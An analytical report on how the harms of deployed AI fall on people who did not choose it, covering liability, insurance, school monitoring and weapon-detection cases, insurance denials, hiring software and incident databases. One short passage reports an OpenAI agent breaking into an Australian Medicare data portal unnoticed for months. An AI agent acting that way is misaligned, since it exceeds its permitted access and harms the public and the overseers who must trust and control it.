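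The two safeguards can also weaken each other. Let *q* be the chance that the risky action would do harm, *H* the size of the harm and *m* the share of AI errors that the expert's check catches. A liable developer gains *qH*/2 per unit of added accuracy when nobody checks, but only (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 when the expert does. Checks that catch 80% of errors remove 80% of the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues favour making the operator liable only when checking is critical, and making the developer liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without checks. By that reasoning, a district should be liable for its early, error-prone scanner and the vendor for a later, better one. But the model assumes that whoever is liable pays for all the harm, and nobody pays for all of it in the district's case.

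One response is to raise the damages. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find that liability above the actual harm can improve welfare by discouraging firms from delegating too much to AI. For the district, a simpler reason to consider higher damages is that they can make up for harm that never leads to a payment. If only a tenth of the harm leads to a payment, each payment would have to be 4.5 times the loss to raise *s* to 0.45.

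Another response is strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. Some prominent proposals would still not cover most school cases, such as that of a student who spends a week under suspicion. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues for no-fault liability for manufacturers and deployers, but only for physical injuries. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers catastrophic harm caused by frontier developers and exempts deployers.

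Even a student who gets to court may lose part of her compensation because jurors blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), three mock jurors considered a case about a leaked manuscript and assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The AI system can't pay. If jurors divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault, the victim's share rises from 10% to about 12%, so she recovers less than if the deployer had taken on the whole 15%.

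Liability can also give people a reason not to find out how large *H* is. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that can investigate its product's harms before selling it. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines those whose harm is proven, the firm gains nothing by investigating. If the regulator can ban a product without proof, the firm may investigate because evidence might prevent a ban, provided the fines would leave some profit. The district is in a similar position, since a student's lawyer could use a careful count of false alarms. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, notes that developers can design the record on which their liability will depend. A vendor could, for example, leave out a field for alerts that turned out to be wrong.

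### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to demand safer software. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this pressure extends only as far as liability does. If wrongly flagged students rarely win compensation, the insurer has few claims to pay and little reason to demand safer software.

Insurance can make the district less careful. If it covers the $40,000 for a fixed premium, the district pays the same whether the software raises 100 false alarms or 400. To prevent this, the premium has to vary with the error rate, or the insurer has to require precautions such as a human check before anyone calls the police. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also reports evidence from cyber insurance that fear of liability leads companies to hide what investigators find after an incident, so others can't learn from it.

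Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can raise the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth to the people it is meant to protect. Students don't buy the school district's insurance, but a higher premium could leave the district with less money for counsellors.

### Leaving, complaining and voting

Few families would move house over monitoring software, and the next district may have bought the same product. Still, a small number of departures could put strong pressure on the district. If it lost $15,000 in funding with each departing student and could not cut its costs to match, ten departures would wipe out its $140,000 gain. Leaving works best where families can easily change schools and say why they left. The district itself may find it hard to leave the vendor. Anderson explains that the cost of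 switching locks customers in and that established sellers try to raise it.

Publicity depends on which mistakes people notice. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) imagine a clinic that uses AI to look for cancer. They assume that 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI come to light, compared with 10% of the false alarms it causes and 1% of the cancers found thanks to it. Using the AI more than doubles the value of the outcomes, from 0.18 to 0.40, but expected blame reduces the value to the clinic itself to 0.15, so the clinic would do better to drop the AI. They compare this with Cruise, whose self-driving taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ones, according to a 2023 report. About a week after the report, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and California withdrew the company's licence.

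Bad publicity can therefore make a payer more cautious than the total harm justifies. But it may also make schools too willing to risk flagging students wrongly. A student the software missed could be on the news, while a false alarm usually stays between the family and the school, so administrators have one more reason to prefer a sensitive setting.

Many American school boards are elected, so parents can also vote against the people who approved the purchase. But most students can't vote, and 200 flagged students have at most a few hundred parents among the voters of a large district. Those parents must weigh the scanner against everything else the board does. A problem that affects all 20,000 families, such as software reading private messages, is more likely to decide an election.

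A tax wouldn't depend on anyone suing, leaving or voting. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI firms that make large private gains without bearing all the losses they impose on others, which is the standard argument for taxing an externality. In the district, a charge of more than $700 per false alarm would cancel the $140,000 gain. Someone independent would have to count the false alarms, and the district could lower its bill by choosing a less sensitive setting, which would miss more students in danger.

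### Whose costs go in the ledger

An operator can also leave out other people's losses while doing its accounts conscientiously. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to score a deployed language-model system as a whole:

*U − λ(C*<sub>run</sub>* + C*<sub>retry</sub>* + C*<sub>review</sub>* + Σ pₖLₖ)*

Here *U* is the value of the work done correctly, the three *C* terms are the costs of running the system, retrying and human review, and *pₖ* and *Lₖ* are the probability of each kind of failure and the damage it does. The factor *λ* converts costs into the same units as value. Abbas and colleagues warn that if *L* includes only what a failure costs the operator, it omits harm to users and third parties. A system may then score well despite doing a lot of damage, as long as the people it harms can claim little or nothing.

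They therefore count damage to everyone, and count compensation only once, because it moves a loss from one party to another. The district's $40,000 is already part of the $400,000, so it should not be added again. They would leave a harm out of the sum and cap its probability instead if the people exposed did not accept the risk, or if any dollar figure for the harm would be a guess. The cap should hold for each affected group. In the earlier example, a limit of 2% a year would permit the district's average false-alarm rate of 1% but not the 10% rate among students learning English.

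Abbas and colleagues propose this way of accounting but have not tested whether operators would use it. They recognise that an operator has an interest in low estimates and loose caps, and suggest that regulators, independent auditors or the communities at risk help to set both.

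## School cases: monitoring, weapon detection, teacher scoring and classroom chatbots

An operator can count harm this carefully only if it knows how often its system is wrong, and few schools know this. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that companies selling monitoring software don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can learn them only where a school has tracked its own alerts. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, had tracked its alerts, and the Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request.

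### Scanning student accounts in Lawrence, Kansas

The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract in 2023 with Gaggle, whose software scans students' school email, documents and pictures for signs of suicide, violence, bullying and drug use. The school board approved the contract on a consent agenda, a list of items that members routinely pass in a single vote without discussion. Board member G.R. Gordon-Ross, a software developer, strongly supported the purchase but thought afterwards that the board should have had a presentation and a chance to ask questions, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*.

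When the software flags something, a Gaggle employee reviews it. If the employee thinks it might be serious, the company alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check on the rare occasions when nobody at the school answers. In Lawrence, people at the company and then at the school therefore reviewed a flag before it had any consequence for the student.

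Scanning began in November 2023. By mid-December it had produced 188 alerts, about 95% of them in a non-urgent category called "Questionable Content" and nine in the most urgent one. Many alerts arrived outside school hours, and some went to mental-health staff who had received no training. The superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised to the staff at a board meeting and promised to fix the settings. Students and parents first heard about the software in an email that December. Jack Tell, an editor of the Lawrence High School newspaper, said he and his colleagues had to press officials every week for six or seven months before the officials would talk.

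Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework alone caused more than 200 false alarms. Lawrence looks better than the invented district, where about 92% of alerts are false, but the other third of Lawrence's alerts includes anything that staff thought worth following up. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved* reports a different count, which Lewis gave the board in July 2024. The software had flagged 260,000 items and the district had acted on 1,000. Of those, 28 (fewer than 3%) were "possible student situations", which bring in a mental health coordinator.

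An alert that was a nonissue for an administrator could still be unpleasant for the student. The principal's office summoned students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their work as nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, and the students could show that it was mistaken only because some of them had kept copies at home. Natasha Torkzaban, another editor, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Another flagged file was a copy of *Romeo and Juliet*. Security officers sometimes escorted students to the office.

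The student journalists also tested the software. An email to a teacher containing the word "suicide" never reached the teacher because the software diverted it to Gaggle, which passed it to administrators, and nobody told the sender. Administrators told the editors to stop testing. Torkzaban said some students had stopped reporting worrying messages from friends because they assumed a teacher could already see them. If she is right, the software put some of the students it was meant to protect in more danger.

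#### The case for the software

District officials credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and Lewis said staff believed that some alerts had saved lives. The district also reasonably pointed out that its older filter, which it ran alongside Gaggle during the first weeks, matched keywords regardless of context and produced 546,572 detections for review, most of them false. Elsewhere, a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who receives three or four alerts a month, told reporters that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, though students find ways around it once they know about it.

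The company makes larger claims. Rountree (2026), who handles Gaggle's government relations, told Montana legislators that its work had helped save the lives of 30 students there in three school years. Gaggle monitors nearly 30,000 students in the state. If it monitored that many throughout, the claim amounts to about 33 lives saved per 100,000 students a year, roughly three times the national suicide rate for 15- to 19-year-olds. Montana's suicide rate is well above average, but the count probably includes many students who were in distress and would have survived anyway. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects to Gaggle's national figure of 5,790 lives saved between 2018 and 2023 because the company designed the measure. Still, if only one in ten of the Montana students would otherwise have died, Gaggle helped save three children, and many parents would accept a lot of needless trips to the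 principal's office for that.

Board member Anne Costello defended the software as a "trade for the greater good", and the board renewed it in July 2024 by six votes to one, for about $53,000 a year. How good the trade is depends a great deal on what a district does with an alert. In a chat with friends, a 13-year-old at a Tennessee school that used Gaggle made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning, and according to her parents' lawsuit she was strip-searched and spent the night in jail. A state law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A vendor may have no control over how a school responds to an alert. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

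#### The lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued in August 2025. They allege that scanning every student's files without suspicion is an illegal search under the Fourth Amendment, and that it violates their First Amendment rights, partly because officials could see the student newspaper's unpublished work. They want damages and a court order to stop the scanning. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, the district answers that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school provides. It also argues that the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law, permitted the monitoring and "perhaps even required" it.

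In April 2024, the district had agreed, as a compromise, to remove Gaggle from about 160 devices used by journalism students. The students allege that it never honoured the exemption. They also sought emergency relief from a ban on the newspaper's coverage of the lawsuit, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas refused the request in its *Memorandum and Order* (2025), noting that the district had already withdrawn the ban.

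That autumn the district asked Judge Kathryn Vratil to dismiss much of the case because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith discovered that the district had switched to ManagedMethods, a product that does much the same job, and had left this out of its filings (*School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*). Jeanice Swift, who had succeeded Lewis as superintendent, said the new vendor would save about $35,000 a year. The board had not voted on the change.

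Vratil ruled in April 2026 that switching vendors did not end the dispute, but she removed the school board and two administrators from the case. According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, she also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them. This seriously limits lawsuits by students. The trial is due to start on 4 January 2027, more than three years after the scanning began, and anyone who was in tenth grade or above at the start would normally have left school by then.

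The students have so far won more under the open-records law than on their constitutional claims. They requested contracts and internal messages about the change of vendor, and the district asked for almost $13,000 to process the requests. After months of delay, Vratil ordered the district to comply. Swift testified that the district had worried about student privacy and the unusual breadth of the requests. In June 2026 Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith, and she cited evidence that officials were concerned with managing public perception, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July she set the award at $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* reports.

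That is more than twice the yearly price of Gaggle and over three times what the district expected to save by replacing it. The bill gives a district good reason to answer records requests on time but no direct reason to reduce false alarms, because it would have been the same had every alert been correct. No court has decided whether the monitoring is legal. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, quotes one of the students, Suzana Kennedy, who found the pace frustrating but thought the fight was worth finishing.

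### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to check security camera images for guns. A false alarm there can bring armed police, whereas in Lawrence it usually led to an awkward conversation. The school system chose the software, and students could benefit if it spots a real gun early, but anyone who walks past a camera bears the risk of a mistake.

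On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged him as carrying a gun. The table takes the school system's timeline from the East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* and the students' allegations from *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

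| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's human reviewers | Allegedly missed the error and forwarded the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator from the county police | Looked at the image and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, allegedly by sending a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active |
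| After 7:17 | The school resource officer | Called the local police precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the students, officers pointed guns at four teenagers, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The software had flagged only one of the four. Allen told a local television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die, ABC 17 News reports. The officers found the chips, took off his handcuffs and showed him the picture from the alert.

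The people responsible for checking the alert correctly cancelled it within two minutes. That meant they would not call the police, but it did not stop anyone else from calling. Building staff also received alerts "for awareness", so the principal had an image of an apparent gun and could send it to a police officer. The school system says that staff receive cancellations as well as alerts, so someone only had to check the latest message before acting on an earlier one.

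Each handover also removed information. The safety officials knew they were judging a computer's guess, but the patrol officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. An officer who knew software had raised the alarm and three people had rejected it would probably have approached four teenagers differently. The principal's mistake is easy to understand, since a principal who ignores a real gun may have to live with the deaths that follow, so a district can't rely on everyone in the chain to stay calm and sceptical. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert.

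Spokespeople for the company and the schools said that the technology was working, according to The Baltimore Banner, and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended its use. The claim is true if it means only that the software sends doubtful images to people who can reject them, but that describes only what happened up to 7:06. The following month, the state's inspector general for education found that the software had not shown bias and had reacted to Allen's hand movement, not to the bag. The inspector general also called for more training, the Banner reports. An investigator can learn from one incident what the camera recorded, but a single incident is weak evidence for ruling out bias, which would show up as a difference in error rates across many students.

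The school system said it would remind staff of the procedure in their annual safety training. On 17 November 2026, the four students, who are Black, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They allege that the police searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students" without protocols against false alerts. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for checking and cancelling alerts. The case is only weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

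Naming everyone in one suit makes sense here because the students don't have to work out in advance how a court would divide the blame. If they sued only Omnilert, the company could point out that officials had cancelled its alert 11 minutes before the principal revived it. The schools, if sued alone, could point to the company's reviewers and the police.

### Houston's teacher scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, spent years under a scoring system whose results they had no practical way to check, whereas the students in Baltimore County could at least see the picture that had got them into trouble. The Houston school district paid SAS, a software company, to estimate how much each teacher had added to her students' test results. The district used the scores for bonuses from 2007, and a few years later also for appraisals and decisions about whose contract to renew. The system, called EVAAS,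 was a statistical model from before the era of chatbots, but its benefits and risks also fell on different people. The district got scores it could use to manage thousands of people, students stood to gain if the scores identified good teaching, and a teacher could lose her job if her score was wrong.

A *value-added* score compares how much a teacher's students improved with how much the model expected them to improve, given their earlier results. Houston divided that difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance:

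*index = (actual growth − expected growth) / standard error*

An index of −2 or lower put a teacher in the bottom category, while anything between −1 and 1 counted as no detectable difference from the average. Suppose a class grows 3 points less than expected. If the standard error is 1.5, the index is −2 and the teacher is in the bottom category, but if it is 4, the index is −0.75 and she is rated average. To contest the result, she would need to know whether the expected growth and the standard error were right, and a model calculated both from data on other teachers' students as well as her own.

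SAS treated its program as a trade secret, and the district did not audit the scores. During the later lawsuit, the teachers' expert got more access to the program than any teacher had but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost the district money and could change other teachers' scores. The district therefore had a reason to leave known errors uncorrected.

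The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution lets a public body use a fairly imprecise tool as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. But he allowed a trial on their claim that the district could not take away a teacher's protected interest in her job without giving her a meaningful chance to check the score. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, and that the remedy would be for the district to stop basing such decisions on them.

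A teacher needs data and a statistician to prove that a model is inaccurate, but to argue that nobody will let her check it, she needs only to show that she asked and could not. That argument depended on the district being a public body and on the teachers having a legal interest in their jobs, so it would be much weaker for someone whom a private company can dismiss at will.

Houston let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016 and settled the case in October 2017, before it reached trial. It agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify the scores, and it paid $237,000 towards legal costs. No court determined whether any individual teacher's score was wrong. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a district that gave teachers a real way to check and correct their scores could still use the scores.

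### Gemini in Google's classroom products

On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want Google to "eliminate" Gemini, its AI model and chatbot, from its education products, and they aren't asking for money. They allege that Google is damaging children's education and well-being in pursuit of market share. Unlike the others, their complaint doesn't depend on an error, because the allegation could be true even if every answer Gemini gave a student were correct.

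School systems choose Google's products and sign the agreements, and students have to use them for schoolwork. Parents suing to block Google's AI tools in schools say that more than 150 million students worldwide do so. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports that about 80% of American classrooms have Google's inexpensive Chromebook laptops. Schools get cheap computers and software that work together, and students may get useful help with their work. Google gets a very large number of young users who did not choose its products. According to Mion's *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (2026), the parents claim that the company essentially forces students to use its chatbot.

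Google replied that it designs its tools "to support classroom learning", not to maximise screen time or engagement. It said it gives schools and educators control, including over access, and would review the claims. The control Google describes goes to the payer. A district that can switch Gemini off has some control, but a fourteen-year-old whose district leaves it on has none, and neither do her parents unless the district listens to them.

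Students have to use the software their district picks, but even the district's control has become less certain. In November, Google said that students using its classroom software would lose access to its search engine unless their school system also opted in to AI, and it has said that it cannot take AI out of its search products. A district that wants search without a chatbot therefore has to find another search engine, and some are looking for one. In a letter to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, Democratic members of Congress accused Google of using its dominance in search to coerce schools.

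Large districts have more leverage over vendors than a family does. In September, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the country, announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. Los Angeles disabled Google's AI Mode on students' school-issued devices at the start of the school year, and the AI summaries in Google searches in November. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that the district was not bound to Google's products. A rural district with one technician may find it harder to credibly threaten to switch.

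The broad remedy the parents want would take Gemini away from districts that want it and from students whose own parents welcome the help. A narrower order could let any district refuse Gemini without losing search, or let a family refuse it without the child falling behind in class. That would address the compulsion, but it would not satisfy parents who think the product is bad for children in general. They will need evidence of harm to learning or well-being, which is less visible than a teenager being handcuffed. The court had not ruled on these questions by early December 2026.

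### What four cases can establish

A single well-documented case can disprove a general assurance. Kenwood disproves the claim that a human check is enough to keep a false alarm from bringing armed police, because three people checked the alarm correctly and the police still came. Lawrence shows that a lawsuit can outlast a student's time at school. Cases are also good evidence about recourse because they record what people tried and what they got. In both Lawrence and Houston, the money secured through the courts or a settlement went to legal costs, and neither payment depended on how many people the system had harmed or how badly.

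These cases don't show how often any of this happens. Kenwood is one armed response, and unless we know how many alerts Omnilert sends, we can't tell whether the rate is one in twenty or one in twenty thousand. Thousands of school districts use monitoring software, and the handful in the news are not a random sample, since Lawrence had student journalists who knew how to request records, Houston's teachers had a union, and the police at Kenwood were wearing cameras.

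Successes also tend to stay out of the news. A student who is alive because someone read her email is unlikely to give an interview about it, and her school has good reason to protect her privacy. The known cases may therefore understate both the harm and the benefit, and not necessarily by the same amount. Comparing the two requires counts of alerts, errors and outcomes across whole districts, including for students who never complained.

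## Cases outside schools and counts of who is harmed

Outside schools, the people at risk can have a closer connection to the buyer than students do, or a much more distant one. A patient, for example, has a contract with the insurer whose software predicts when she should leave rehabilitation. A woman shown in a faked nude picture may never learn which program made it.

### UnitedHealth's care predictions

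Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer relied on nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage. But according to Potter, a critic of the industry, internal documents show that the subsidiary that built the tool set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 19-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, although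 staff would have had more leeway with individual patients if the target applied only to the average.

UnitedHealth is the payer, the deployer and, through its subsidiary, the vendor, so a single corporate group keeps the savings when a stay is cut short. The patient has no say over the software, but her contract with the insurer gives her a legal footing that a student lacks. According to Midpage's summary of the rulings, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge found that federal Medicare law overrides several of the state-law claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance documents.

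The best-known figure from the complaint is that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so this isn't the error rate for all denials, though it is often quoted as one. Out of 10,000 patients with a denial, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 denials might all have been right or all wrong, so the appeals alone are compatible with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a rate below 90%, but some who didn't appeal may have been too ill. An insurer with these figures could reverse every appealed denial and still keep nearly all the savings from its denials.

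Private Medicare plans as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, Potter reports. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, or over 300,000.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for seeking class-action status (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Delay hurts elderly patients even more than it hurt the Lawrence students who graduated before their trial.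 In July the plaintiffs' lawyers had to ask the court to replace another plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

### Job applicants and Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and got none of them. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him sue Workday itself on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring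 decisions. Neither ruling decided whether Workday is right.

An applicant has no contract with the vendor and usually none with the employer. She has to use the employer's website, but she doesn't see the scoring. The employer has little reason to check whether it wrongly rejected her, because it will usually hire another good applicant and never learn of the mistake.

Sharing a vendor can also make employers more likely to all reject the same qualified applicant. Suppose that she tries ten employers, and that each has an even chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same software with the same settings, it is 1 in 2. Real employers configure the software differently and have people review some applications, so the true figure would lie in between. An applicant may face the same product a hundred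 times, whereas a student whom one district's scanner misreads can hope that her next school uses a different one.

### Nudification tools

A nudification tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The output the user wants is what harms the person in the picture, so a more accurate version would be worse for her. In the other cases, the system harms someone when it makes a mistake, or as a side effect of saving money.

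Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe what happened after students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nudes of female classmates in 2023. Parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded a stronger response from the school, which promised to teach students about the misuse of AI. Some students and staff reportedly saw the images in private group chats, but the police investigation recovered none, which made it hard to establish who had created them.

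It can be equally hard to find a vendor to hold responsible. Where incident reports named the tool, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found that its makers had built it on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody can recall such a model from thousands of private computers, whereas a company that runs its own model can change it for everyone at once. Elon Musk's company xAI had that control over its chatbot Grok. In late December 2025 an update to Grok let people sexualise pictures of real women and minors, and TIME cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. The EU has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026. Li and colleagues object that laws against spreading such images, like the American Take It Down Act, still leave victims with the work of getting them removed.

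### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

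In this case, the body that ran the portal was an outsider too. Australian patients could complain to their government, but the government, unlike a school district, could not have ended the risk by cancelling a contract, and it didn't know there was a problem for about three months. The effects were minor, so the case is weak evidence about how much damage agents do. It is better evidence about whether outsiders find out about the risks they bear, because even a national government depended on someone else to tell it that it had been at risk.

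### Counting incidents by who was harmed

Li and colleagues studied how often generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) harms people who don't use it. They took reports from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth, coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

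People counted as "interacting" if they dealt with the system directly and intentionally, including individual users, organisations using the system, and its developers and deployers. Everyone else was "non-interacting", including the subject of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording), a magazine that unknowingly received AI-written stories, a community such as visual artists, and society at large. Most incidents harmed non-interacting people or groups. The most common harm was loss of autonomy, for example through impersonation, and in all but one case it affected non-interacting people or groups. Interacting people were harmed mostly by the system's own errors, especially made-up facts.

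Two of the coding rules probably affect the result. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot had persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident as if that had been the wrong decision. They also recorded no more than two harms and two affected parties per incident. When there were more than two harms, they kept the most severe, and severity depended partly on the size of the affected group. If an incident hurt a user, a community and society, the user could therefore be left out. This rule tilts the count towards outsiders, but only for incidents with more than two affected parties.

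Malicious use, which covers fraud, disinformation, defamation and sexual images made without consent, appeared in 198 incidents, or about 40%. Deepfakes were behind much of it. A scammer who clones a voice has little in common with a school district that buys a scanner, so it matters how far the result depends on malicious cases. Suppose, for illustration, that three-quarters of all incidents harmed outsiders, including every malicious one. Then about 176 of the remaining 301, or 58%, would also have harmed outsiders, which is still a majority but a much smaller one.

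#### What gets into the databases

The databases rely on published reports, mostly from the news. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and too few problems that companies find in their own testing. People who secretly use AI at work have good reason to keep quiet. Harm that builds up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, has no single event for a journalist to report. If much of this harm falls on users, the databases would overstate the share that falls on outsiders.

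A few volunteers can also affect the totals. Richards and colleagues note that a few people, most of them editors of the AI Incident Database, have submitted hundreds of reports each. About a third of the incidents involving government systems with a known developer concerned the police, which may partly reflect those editors' interests.

A more basic problem is that incident counts don't measure how many people were harmed. The AI Incident Database treats an ongoing episode as one incident, so the roughly 800 alerts that Lawrence officials judged to be nonissues would make at most one entry, and a single fake advertisement with Tom Hanks's face might also make one. Even a perfect count of incidents would not be enough to calculate a student's chance of a false alarm.

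### A count with the opposite result

Velázquez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, had language models classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the results, the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. In a third count, Richards and colleagues labelled 962 incidents by hand, also covering AI of all kinds, and allowed one incident to have several groups of victims.

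| Count | Incidents | Systems | Who classified them | Whom the incidents harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velázquez and colleagues | 639 | All AI | Language models | Mostly the person interacting |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Generative AI | Two researchers | Mostly people and groups not interacting |
| Richards and colleagues | 962 | All AI | Two researchers | The public in 39%, users in 35%, vulnerable people in 34% |

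Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the systems covered. Generative AI makes it easy to produce something that hurts a third person, and they point to a separate study of speech generators in which most harms also fell on people other than the user. Many incidents involving older AI put the user in danger. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents in which a big technology company had both built and run the system. But older AI also harms many people who aren't using it, such as those whom police arrest because of a false facial-recognition match.

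The third count suggests that the systems can't be the whole explanation. It covers all AI, yet users suffered harm in only 35% of incidents, or about 337. If the 639 incidents are all among the 962, users were harmed in at most 53% of the 639, which is not a vast majority. The later incidents, with their many deepfakes, can't account for the difference. The counts must therefore differ in how they classify the same kinds of victims.

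The most likely reason is that "interacting" can mean different things. A job applicant types her details into Workday's website, so a coder could reasonably say that she interacts with the system directly. Li and colleagues would probably disagree, because she doesn't intentionally deal with the software that scores her. Richards and colleagues call her a "participant", someone who has to deal with AI because she is doing something else. They classify students harmed as students under "public", because children cannot avoid going to school. The same captive users can therefore count as interacting in one study and as outsiders in another.

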